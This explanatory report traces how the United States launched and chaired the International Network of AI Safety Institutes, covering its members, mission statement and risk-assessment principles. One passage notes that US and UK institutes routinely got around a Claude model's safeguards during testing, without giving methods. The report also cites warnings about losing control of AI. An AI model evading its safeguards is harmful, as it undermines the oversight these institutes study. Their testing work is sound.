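# The US role in founding and steering the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

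## What is the network, and who belongs to it?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its ten members are nine countries and the European Union. The United States convened the other nine members in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and became its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed the network and the United Kingdom became coordinator, but the membership stayed the same. The US body in the network has also changed its name twice since the launch.

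### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body, or an office with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Most have no power to regulate. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described three kinds of work at the new institutes in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Staff research how models behave and how to measure it, test models (ideally before release), and write guidance for companies and the rest of government. It is unusual for one public body to do all three. According to CSIS, governments need their own staff who can do each part because the technology moves fast and the science of testing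 it is young.

CSIS compared the institutes with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the highway agency also sets national safety standards, whereas AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the US institute, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes. An institute in that position can test what a developer chooses to share and publish its findings, but it cannot order the developer to recall a model.

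The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) began work in early 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly, then its director, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests. Those commitments did not rest on a statute. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to authorise the institute in law. In late June 2026, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had just advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to do so. An administration can easily rename or redirect a body that has no statute of its own, and the Trump administration turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 into the Center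 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The Associated Press reports that the US body formally remains in the Commerce Department and that the head of its parent institute is also its acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, so the centre may no longer follow its formal chain of command in practice.

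The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2024 CSIS put UK AISI's budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year, compared with around $10 million for most members' institutes. The more established institutes employed 20 to 30 people at the time. In 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure.

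### A forum with no powers of its own

The network's founding text, from San Francisco, is a mission statement of about a page rather than a treaty. In it, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) call their bodies "technical organisations" and the network "a forum". They set out four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion). Each of the four opens with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement has no ratification clause and no penalty for a member that does nothing. The members also undertook to act only in line with their existing mandates, so joining gave no institute powers that its own government had withheld.

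The network therefore cannot regulate anyone. Its mission statement places no duties on developers and gives the network no right of access to their models. Developers arrange access with individual institutes, and an agreement that lets the US body test a system before release does not by itself let Japan or Kenya see it. CSIS warned that the law may also limit what institutes can tell one another about a model.

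The members started with few rules for running the group. The Seoul Statement of Intent, signed by governments in May 2024, does not cover leadership or voting, though CSIS treats it as the network's founding document. CSIS inferred that the default was a flat structure in which members decide by consensus or opt in to particular projects. NIST's *FACT SHEET* of 20 November 2024 named US AISI as the first chair and said the members would discuss governance, structure and how often to meet in San Francisco. The UK took over a leading role a year later with the title "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the UK would help shape the members' work but did not mention any authority over them.

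The network appears to run on the time and budgets of its members' institutes, though no official document directly addresses whether it has staff or money of its own. The mission statement, the US fact sheet and the British announcement of December 2025 do not mention a secretariat or a common budget. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a secretariat with a small permanent staff, and separate tiers for core members, associates and observers. There is no public sign that the members adopted either idea. The more than $11 million advertised in the US fact sheet is the total of pledges by individual governments and foundations for research on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered), not a fund for the network to spend.

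The network's activity consists of meetings, joint tests and documents. Its members now tend to meet alongside large research conferences, because the people they want to talk to are already there. They met in San Diego in December 2025 alongside NeurIPS, and in Seoul in July 2026 alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their papers appear on the national institutes' websites.

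### The members

Some of the ten members sent an institute based in a ministry or standards agency, others sent one based in a research organisation, and a few had no institute to send. CSIS recorded these arrangements just before the launch. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute's account of the 2026 Seoul meeting, uses the current names of the French and Canadian bodies.

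| Member | Body | Home, or position when it joined |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute at the launch | The government had not clearly said whether it would create one |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | The government had pledged C$50 million for an institute in April 2024 |
| European Union | EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with regulatory duties under the EU's AI Act |
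| France | No named institute at the launch; later the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Two research institutions, LNE and Inria, had announced a joint evaluation programme in May 2024 |
| Japan | Japan's AI safety institute | Information Technology Promotion Agency |
| Kenya | No institute at the launch | The government had not clearly said whether it would create one |
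| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | South Korea's AI safety institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | US AISI, later CAISI, now CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department |

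CSIS reviewed the members' public statements and listed nine functions an institute might have, from research to promoting innovation. Only the EU AI Office had the job of investigating breaches of domestic rules. It can therefore use what it learns in the network's technical discussions when it investigates companies, most of them American, while the other institutes mainly test and advise.

Because of the gaps in the list, the mission statement uses the awkward phrase "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", and a simple count of institutes would be misleading. It is safe to say the network has ten members, the figure in the 2024 fact sheet. NIST's later phrase "ten countries" counts the EU as a country.

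### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A recent American example is DualChem, which Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI, developed with the US centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scores like these make models easy to compare, but a benchmark becomes less useful if its questions circulate widely, because models may learn those questions rather than the skill being tested. Scale keeps its data private for this reason.

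Scores also depend on how the tester sets up the model, which may do better with a different prompt or more attempts. Testers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and they have to decide whether to measure that or the performance an ordinary user would see. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this choice among the points on which the members agree. A model is the trained program itself, while a system is the product around it, with its tools, instructions and filters. The members agree that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but they have not settled how.

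In a joint testing exercise, several members design or run a test together, chiefly to compare their methods rather than to judge the model. For their first, the members used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an institute can run it without the developer's help. This is important for the network because it has no right of access to models. Pre-deployment testing, by contrast, takes place before the developer releases a model and requires the developer's consent.

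A fixed rule can check an answer when the right one is a number or a letter, but someone or something has to read free text. An automated judge is a language model that reads and scores another model's answers. This saves much human labour over thousands of responses, but the judge can make mistakes. Testers can check for them by having people score some of the same answers.

### Names and dates

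Both of the network's leading institutes dropped "safety" from their names before the network did. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the network's change as part of that pattern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK and the United States announce the first two AI safety institutes |
| 21 May 2024 | Governments issue the Seoul Statement of Intent at the AI Seoul Summit, where US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces the network |
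| 20–22 November 2024 | The members launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as chair |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
| December 2025 | After a meeting in San Diego the network takes its present name and the UK becomes coordinator |
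| 13 February 2026 | The network publishes points of consensus and open questions on evaluation |
| July 2026 | The network completes its first best-practice guidance and meets in Seoul |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |

Official pages may use new names for old events. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI founded the network in November 2024, but US AISI took part in the launch, and no body was called CAISI until June 2025. The page also credits CAISI alone with founding the network, although ten members launched it under a joint statement.

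The names have become more confusing since 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", including on their websites. For now the two terms have the same legal meaning. The order does not require agencies to alter historical documents, but older web pages have changed. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) is dated June 2017, but NIST last modified it the day after Trump signed the order. The "SI-driven uplift" in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) means the extra help a person gets from AI. Journalists also use new names when describing earlier events. FedScoop, for example, dates Scale's partnership with CAISSI to February 2025, when the American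 partner was still called US AISI.

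## Why did the United States launch the network in 2024?

In press releases, speeches and interviews between May and November 2024, US officials said they wanted governments to test advanced AI in compatible ways, so that developers would not face conflicting rules in different markets. They also wanted the United States to lead the work, and they hoped to make better use of a small pool of experts. Analysts in Washington said the United States had another motive, which officials did not state openly. It wanted to work alongside the European Union's AI regulator before the regulator wrote its rules for American companies.

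### From the Seoul statement to the San Francisco invitation

The network's founding document dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed it, and the UK government published it as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories wanted policymakers to have reliable, reproducible evidence about AI safety, so they agreed to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, which roughly means that institutes should divide the work and be able to use one another's results. Their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring incidents and writing evaluations together, but all of these steps are optional.

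The network appears only in the last paragraph, as a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The signatories did not name the partners or set a date for a meeting. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* that her department and US AISI would help launch the network. US AISI would also bring the institutes together later that year in the San Francisco area, where it had recently set up an office and hoped to recruit.

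Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the network. The UK government presented it as a joint commitment by all the signatories and traced it back to Britain's own institute, the first in the world. The think tank CSIS wrote that Raimondo launched it. In July 2024, Gregory Allen, who directs CSIS's AI centre, interviewed US AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). He told her he was sure the United States had been very influential in negotiating the Seoul text, and she neither confirmed nor denied it. The documents show that the United States announced the network and organised its first meeting, but not that it had the idea first.

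The network also extended a set of two-way arrangements. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with the United Kingdom on cooperation between their institutes. The same month it agreed with the EU that US AISI and the EU AI Office would develop evaluation tools together, and the Atlantic Council (2024) listed that agreement among those the Seoul statement built on. In its May announcement, the Commerce Department also mentioned work with Japan, Canada and Singapore. Linking ten members in pairs, however, would take 45 separate agreements.

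US AISI published its strategic vision on the day of the Seoul statement. It starts from the premises that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute identified several obstacles, including a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models, immature testing methods, and poor coordination within and between countries. One of its three goals was to support institutions and coordination around AI safety, and the network was the international part of that goal.

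Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken named the members four months later, on 18 September according to NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), they set the first meeting for 20 and 21 November. Each member would send technical experts from its institute or an equivalent government office. The experts were to choose priorities and start work before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. People from companies, universities and civil society would join parts of the meeting.

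Some of those outsiders still found the plan unclear. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), a summary from the same month, includes requests for greater transparency about the network's aims and for the network to address a range of risks and harms.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials' most basic reason was safety. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo told the San Francisco meeting that governments need to know that AI systems are safe. She argued that they therefore had to advance the science of testing quickly and agree on international best practices. The risks she named ranged from explicit deepfakes of children to bioterrorism, and she mentioned that some experts fear human extinction. Kelly had explained in July that this work called for cooperation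 abroad because AI is developed and used across borders.

In NIST's fact sheet for the launch, the Commerce and State departments gave an explicitly commercial motive. They wrote that the United States hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", in which developers would have to satisfy a different set of rules from each government. Kelly expected more countries to pass AI laws and thought it would help if they first reached some consensus on testing and on reducing risks. US AISI could try to make sure that new foreign laws relied on tests American companies already knew.

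Raimondo applied similar reasoning to regulation in general. She said that safety work builds trust, speeds adoption and avoids "the risk of overly burdensome regulation from government". Yet in the same speech she said that nobody should release a system that governments cannot certify as safe, which would be a much heavier burden than anything US AISI could impose. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at US AISI from April 2024 to January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that its staff took pains to say they did not certify models. He stressed that he was giving his own views. At least one company leader at the meeting supported binding rules. TIME reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told the audience that he supported mandatory testing but wanted governments to be careful about how they did it.

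The wish to avoid a patchwork led to the more technical aim of making tests comparable. Kelly wanted the members to move towards "aligned, interoperable standards and testing". Allen gave her a hypothetical example in which the EU tolerates less risk and requires a safety score of 10, while the United States accepts a 5. If both governments measure safety in the same way, a developer can compare one score with both pass marks. If they measure it differently, the developer needs separate technical work and compliance staff for each market. CSIS later extended the example to ten metrics in ten jurisdictions, and warned that the cost would often be prohibitive and that such differences act as barriers to trade.

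Kelly called this "one of the outcomes that we want to see", so it was an official aim, although the example was Allen's. Even with a common scale, governments would still have to decide whether to accept one another's results, and the Seoul signatories did not promise to accept them. A developer could therefore face the same test ten times. That would still be cheaper than ten different tests, because the developer could prepare for all of them at once.

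Kelly also wanted to save money and expert time. Governments and companies spent only a fraction as much on AI safety as on AI development, she told CSIS, so the new institutes should not all do the same work. She mentioned Canadian research on reducing risks and Singaporean work on detecting and authenticating synthetic content. If the institutes built on one another's results, each could work on fewer topics and do that work better. She described the network as a way to "bring the nerds together", unlike the summits, which were for ministers and heads of government. She already thought the members might test open-source models jointly.

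US AISI had its own reasons to look for help, as it was short of money and staff. Congress had neither authorised nor funded it, so the Commerce Department had to pay for the team with what Reich called "couch change" in its budget. Stanford lent Reich to the institute at no cost to the government. He remembered about 20 to 25 people at a staff retreat in the summer of 2024. This was a small group to develop tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, write guidance and run an international network.

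Officials spoke openly about American leadership. Kelly hoped the network would provide "an opportunity for U.S. leadership", and said that a country ahead in AI innovation could lead equally in safety. She cited aviation as a precedent, because other countries had adopted safety requirements that reflected American expertise. She acknowledged that US AISI, by contrast, would offer guidance and best practices, not requirements. Raimondo made a more political case in May, when she said she wanted the rules for AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

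The evidence that national security motivated the launch is less direct. In her speech Raimondo said that US AISI focused on a single question, how to root out national security and public safety risks from AI. The launch fact sheet also announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which brought together experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and other bodies. Its purposes included keeping America's lead in AI and preventing adversaries from misusing American technology. But TRAINS was a domestic body led by US AISI, with no foreign institutes involved. The topics for the San Francisco meeting were synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment. National security clearly explains much of US AISI's own work, but it explains less about why the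 United States wanted nine partners, except that a dangerous model from one country can do harm in another.

Officials made all these statements in public, to audiences they wanted to persuade. The statements show which reasons officials expected to be convincing, but not how much each reason influenced the decision.

### Motives that analysts added

CSIS discussed Europe more directly than any official did. Under the EU's AI Act, the EU AI Office had until 2 May 2025 to develop codes of practice for companies whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, almost all of which were American. The codes would cover how these companies find, assess, manage and report serious risks. CSIS thought the office might draw on the network's work if it was mature enough in time. Working with the EU in the network therefore gave the US a chance to influence norms that the EU might later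 apply to American firms. Even if the EU developed the codes alone, US AISI would have direct contact with the people writing them.

When Allen raised the EU's regulatory role with Kelly in July, she talked about global alignment on safety, not about influencing EU law. The argument is the analysts' own, though it fits the official worry about a patchwork. Microsoft funded the CSIS report and, as a developer, stood to gain from uniform tests. Other companies had similar interests, and SIIA, a software industry trade association, welcomed the network as soon as Raimondo announced it. Reich thought companies also liked government testing because it let them say they were not judging their own work, and because it might protect them from liability after an accident.

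The dates do not suggest that officials planned the San Francisco meeting as a way to shape international consensus before a change of administration. Raimondo promised the meeting in May and fixed the date in September, when nobody knew who would win the presidential election, and the deadline she gave was the Paris summit. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) pointed out that the meeting would fall just after the election. Ten days after Donald Trump won, LaRivee (2024), in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, argued that his administration's approach to AI would depend in part on what the outgoing one did with its remaining time, and presented the meeting as one of the outgoing administration's efforts to shape international consensus. The meeting may have served that purpose by November.

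### Who got a place

The members differed slightly from the Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy had signed the statement, and CSIS regarded them as potential members at the time, but neither was on the September list. Kenya was on the list, although it had not signed. The two US departments did not explain either change in their notice. The EU's seat does not account for the absence of Germany and Italy, because France, also an EU country, has its own seat.

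In July, Kelly had mentioned Kenya as one of the countries where safety institutes were appearing. But neither Kenya nor Australia had one when it joined, so a working institute cannot have been a condition of entry. Kenya is the only African member. Including it partly backed up the September notice's line about sharing the benefits of AI equitably around the world, though no official gave this as the reason for inviting it.

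China's absence drew more attention. China had attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, but it did not sign the Seoul statement and was not on the list of members. The May and September announcements do not mention China, but the officials' language implied that the network was for friendly countries. Raimondo spoke in September of "allies and like-minded partners", and Kelly of "trusted allies and partners". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, stressed in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", according to TIME.

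Reich described a choice between two designs. A network based on democracy and human rights would bring together allies and leave China out, while one based on open science would admit any government body that wanted to share tests and results. He added a third option, "strategic ambiguity", in which the founders postpone the decision. The public record looks most like this. The members were all allies or partners of the United States, but the September notice and the launch fact sheet contain no rule excluding China.

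The first argument for a small group is trust. Kelly wanted deep technical conversations, some of which would be sensitive. In the week of the launch, the US and UK institutes reported that they could routinely get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Allies can discuss the methods in detail, but few governments would want to explain them to a rival. CSIS gave practical reasons as well, warning that a larger network would be slower and find it harder to agree, and that even friendly countries might lack the expertise to contribute.

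Both points have limits. The network publishes much of its work, which therefore needs no secrecy. The founders also did not insist on expertise when they admitted two countries that had no institute. If Kenya could join first and build its capacity later, other developing countries could too.

Supporters of a wider network pointed out that the risks cross borders. On the day the San Francisco meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason at length before it answers. The network's ten members cannot make a company like DeepSeek follow a testing method they agree on. Although CSIS was cautious about the network's size, it also thought that developing countries might notice risks that the existing members and their companies had missed.

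An economist in Reich's audience extended the objection, asking whether democracies that set AI standards only among themselves might cause separate professional standards to develop and feed an arms race. He cited the Chinese biologist who edited the genes of twins to make them resistant to HIV and apparently did not expect the outrage that followed. Reich agreed that the danger was real, but pointed out that the biologist had trained at Stanford and belonged to an international field with strong norms. When he broke them, conferences and journals shut him out. In Reich's view, AI research has no comparable norms yet, so including China in a government network would not create them by itself.

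Supporters of the smaller group can also reply that non-members were not completely cut off. The launch fact sheet lists scientists from non-member governments among the participants in San Francisco. Reich mentioned opportunities to include China in "track two" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts. He wanted people outside government to keep such channels open if geopolitics closed the official ones. These dialogues are only a partial answer, because they depend on goodwill and cannot commit a government to anything.

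The disagreement depends largely on what the network is for. If the aim is to work out how to measure a model's abilities, a few capable institutes can do that, and a small group is probably faster. If the aim is for developers everywhere to use those measurements, China's absence is a serious gap. US officials talked about both aims in 2024, but they chose members suited to developing the measurements.

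### What CSIS advised before the launch

Three weeks before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS published recommendations on nine questions that the Seoul signatories had left open. Allen and his colleague Georgia Adamson thought the main danger was that the network would attempt too much, since collaboration takes staff time and money and most of the institutes were only months old. They advised the members to begin with a few projects that they could finish soon, the first being a research agenda. Over the medium term, the members should develop a common approach to testing. Their requirements could differ, but they should at least mean the same thing by terms such as "red teaming", which is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

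CSIS wanted the members to publish a clear statement of their goals, their functions and how they would work together, and perhaps a list of the specific risks they would test for. It suggested the November meeting and the Paris summit as the first deadlines. After that, the members might meet about every six months. They could start by exchanging research, because this costs relatively little. The more mature institutes, such as the American, British and Singaporean ones, could do more of the work, while Kenya and Australia made specialised contributions.

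The network also needed a purpose distinct from those of the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and other bodies already discussing AI. According to CSIS, the network's technical staff gave it one. Under the G7's code of conduct, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, but the code gives little guidance on how to do so, and the institutes could supply the missing methods. Kelly had made a similar point in July, when she said that the network should inform those other discussions.

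CSIS recommended that the network stay open to countries that could show they had something to contribute. The network could work with other countries through partnerships with larger bodies such as the OECD or the G20. CSIS also advised members to keep using the AI summits, even though safety would reportedly be only one of five topics in Paris. A summit on adoption and innovation might even help members present safety as a source of trust instead of "doom and gloom".

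CSIS proposed that members who contributed more money, time and expertise should have a greater say in governing the network. It wanted the United States to lead, but said the country should commit enough resources to deserve the position. By that standard, the United Kingdom had at least as good a claim to be the first chair, because its institute had a far larger budget than the US institute.

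## What did the members agree in San Francisco in November 2024?

The members agreed on two short texts, a mission statement and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. Officials had prepared both before the meeting, and neither binds members to any deadline. The United States became chair, but the documents published at the launch do not specify the chair's powers or term length.

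### The meeting at the Presidio

The Commerce and State departments hosted the meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, the dates Commerce had announced in September. CSIS mistakenly gave the dates as 21 and 22 November in its advance paper. The venue was the Golden Gate Club, an old military officers' club in the Presidio, a national park in San Francisco.

Raimondo had promised the "first get-down-to-work meeting" since the Bletchley and Seoul summits, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. The first day was also a large public event, with hundreds of people attending from government, industry and academia, according to Government Technology's *Nations Discuss AI, Ahead of New Presidential Administration*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. The speakers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Lucilla Sioli, director of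 the EU AI Office; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who advised the state's governor on AI. France sent Clara Chappaz, its first AI minister.

The hosts also invited civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network, but their fact sheet does not name those governments. When the Associated Press asked Raimondo about China in September, she said the organisers were still working out which other scientists might come. She thought every country should be able to agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism. The AP, Chronicle and TIME reports from the meeting do not mention a Chinese participant.

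The hosts divided the work into three tracks. The European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024) explains them in more detail than the American fact sheet. In Track 1, on synthetic content, members discussed ways to show where content came from, and safeguards that stop a model or product from generating illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse. They already had a research agenda and more than $11 million in pledges, and they hoped to bring shared principles to the Paris summit in February.

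The Commission and the US government described this work slightly differently. The Commission called regulatory, educational and market-based measures "essential" alongside technical ones, while the US fact sheet presented NIST's guidance on synthetic content as a set of voluntary approaches. Each was describing the powers it had, since the EU had an AI law to enforce and US AISI did not.

Track 2 covered testing foundation models. The institutes presented a prototype joint test and discussed how to expand it before Paris. Their longer-term goal was "complementary testing", in which members' tests would fit together. In Track 3, the members were to endorse the statement on risk assessment and decide what to do with it next. The Korea AI Safety Institute later gave a presentation that listed the same three tracks as the network's structure. The two-day agenda therefore seems to have become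 a lasting division of labour.

### A close reading of the mission statement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) is dated 21 November, the second day of the meeting. The US government had reported a day earlier that all ten members had agreed to it, so the text was published at the meeting rather than negotiated there.

In the statement, the members aimed to reach a "common technical understanding" of AI safety risks and ways to reduce them. They expected this understanding to support the adoption of "interoperable principles and best practices". They did not specify who would adopt the practices or promise to do so themselves. They described the four areas of work that follow in similarly cautious terms.

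On research, the members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems with the wider scientific community, and to share "the most relevant results, as appropriate". Under this wording, each institute can judge which results are relevant and when to share them. For example, an institute that finds a new way around a model's safeguards could tell the other nine or keep the method to itself.

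The members planned to work towards common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations. Sharing results was potentially more valuable to smaller members than joint exercises. The American and British institutes had just tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together under arrangements with its developer, and a country without such an arrangement might learn a good deal from the results. However, the members did not give one another the right to see evaluation results.

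Under their third area, "Guidance", the members plan to "facilitate shared approaches such as interpreting tests of advanced systems, where appropriate", but they did not commit to issuing guidance. Institutes that run the same test can still disagree about what the result means. For example, two institutes might both find that a model correctly answers 60 per cent of a set of questions about dangerous viruses. One might be alarmed because few graduate students could do as well, while the other might point out that the answers are in textbooks. To interpret the figure in the same way, they need a shared comparison, such as the score of human experts or of a person with a search engine.

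The fourth area is inclusion. The members plan to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development", hoping that this will let more people take part in the science. Hong Yuen Poon, a senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, supported this at the meeting and called for countries to help one another, including developing countries that lack the resources to study AI safety. But the statement gives these countries no criteria for joining the network or procedure for applying, although several think tanks had asked for them.

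In the mission statement, the members wrote that AI presents "enormous opportunities" as well as "potential global risks", but they named none of the risks. CSIS had suggested that they draw up a list. Speakers at the meeting were much more specific. Amodei, who then thought that systems as capable as humans might arrive as early as 2026, told the audience that people might lose control of such systems or use them for bioterrorism and cyberattacks, TIME reported. Omitting a list allowed Kenya and the United States to sign the same statement without agreeing on which dangers came first, but it gave the institutes no help in choosing what to work on.

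The members presented safety work as a way to encourage innovation. They wrote that cooperation would "drive responsible innovation" and widen access to the benefits of AI, and they did not mention that a safety measure might slow a developer down. They also did not mention the American worry about a patchwork of national rules, and the closest they came was to use the word "interoperable".

The members promised only to work towards common practices. They did not agree to recognise one another's tests, a possibility that The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, had raised in *Safer together* before the meeting. Nor did they commit to testing any particular model, spending any money or holding another meeting.

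The members had good reasons to keep the wording loose. Most of the institutes were only months old, at least three members had not yet named one, and an agency like NIST cannot bind the United States to a treaty. A stricter text would have taken longer and might have lost some members. But CSIS had wanted the members to describe their mission, scope and ways of working "in as much detail as possible", and they did not. The loose wording also makes it hard to show that a member has failed to do what it promised.

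### Six aspects of a good risk assessment

The statement on risk assessment is more technical. A risk assessment goes further than an evaluation because it uses test results and other evidence to estimate how likely and serious a harm is and to determine what should be done about it. The EU AI Office coordinated the drafting with the UK, so the US did not lead on every document issued while it chaired the network.

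The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets out six "key aspects" of risk assessment. The members kept the "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" any assessment under their own national and international frameworks, so the aspects are not requirements. The EU, for example, could turn an aspect into a legal duty while the United States treated it as advice.

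The first aspect is that an assessment should be actionable, meaning that someone can use its result to decide how to respond. The members suggest that evaluators define in advance how much risk they will tolerate and which safeguards should follow if a system exceeds that level. For example, an evaluator might decide before testing that a developer should restrict a model if it lets a beginner break into a typical company network. Otherwise, the evaluator or the developer could adjust the threshold after seeing the score. The members did not set any thresholds themselves. They also allow evaluators to focus on certain kinds of risk, chosen by how severe and likely they are and how well society could withstand them.

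The members also agreed that an assessment should be comprehensive, tracing a risk from the laboratory to the harm it could cause once people use the product, and then to the effects of large-scale adoption. Its estimates should be based on evidence and falsifiable, so that later events could prove them wrong. They should also be balanced, taking account of the good AI might do on problems such as those in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This is a very broad assignment for an institute with 20 or 30 staff, which would probably have to use its freedom to prioritise and accept less comprehensive assessments.

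Transparency means that evaluators should disclose their methods and results "to the greatest extent possible". Reproducibility means that they should document the work well enough for an independent evaluator to repeat it and check the result, so it depends on transparency. The members accept that evaluators may withhold information for reasons of safety, privacy or commercial confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, for example, could help someone build one. Independent evaluators also need the same model to repeat a test, but the developer may not give them access or may have changed the model since the first test.

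In a multistakeholder assessment, an evaluator would consult companies, academics, civil society and government, including people whom the system may directly affect. The members want these groups to help plan the work and interpret the results. They also want computer scientists to work with social scientists and specialists in the risk being assessed. For example, an institute testing whether a model helps with fraud would want to hear from bank investigators and victims. Such consultation would be much harder for a test related to nuclear weapons, because few of the people with an interest in the outcome could see the details.

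The iterative aspect means that evaluators should assess a system during development, before release and at regular intervals afterwards, because both the systems and the methods for studying them change. After release, they should watch for misuse and for problems that arise when the system interacts with other systems, and use what they learn in the next assessment. Institutes can do some of this with public versions of a model, but assessing it before release requires the developer's cooperation, which most institutes cannot compel.

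Two institutes could satisfy all six of these aspects and still reach different conclusions about the same model, since the members did not say how to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely large one. The statement is more useful as a checklist for finding gaps in someone else's assessment, such as a missing threshold or a result that nobody can repeat, than as a method.

The members intended to go further. The US departments wrote that they would ask the experts in San Francisco how to put the approach into practice and would build a roadmap. The Commission expected the work to advance by the Paris summit. The network does not appear to have published that roadmap or any other direct follow-up to the six aspects. Its 2026 papers are about evaluation, which is only one part of a risk assessment.

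### What the American chair involved

The source for US chairmanship of the network is the fact sheet that NIST published on 20 November. One paragraph gives the chair as "the United States" and another as US AISI. The mission statement, which all ten members agreed to, does not mention a chair.

A third reading, which emerged later, is that the chair was a person. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, a Korean trade report published by THE AI in July 2025, states that Elizabeth Kelly had held the position herself. She left US AISI in early February 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). THE AI described the role as vacant from then on, although the United States remained the "chair country". The post might not have been left vacant if the members had written down who held it and how to replace that person.

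The fact sheet gives no end date for the chair's term. "Inaugural" implies that others would follow, but the documents do not show whether the members planned a rotation. They also do not give the chair a veto, a casting vote or control of the agenda. The United States hosted the first meeting, issued the main public account of it and helped run the pilot test. A host has some influence through the guest list and the programme, which may have mattered more than a formal power in a group that works by consensus.

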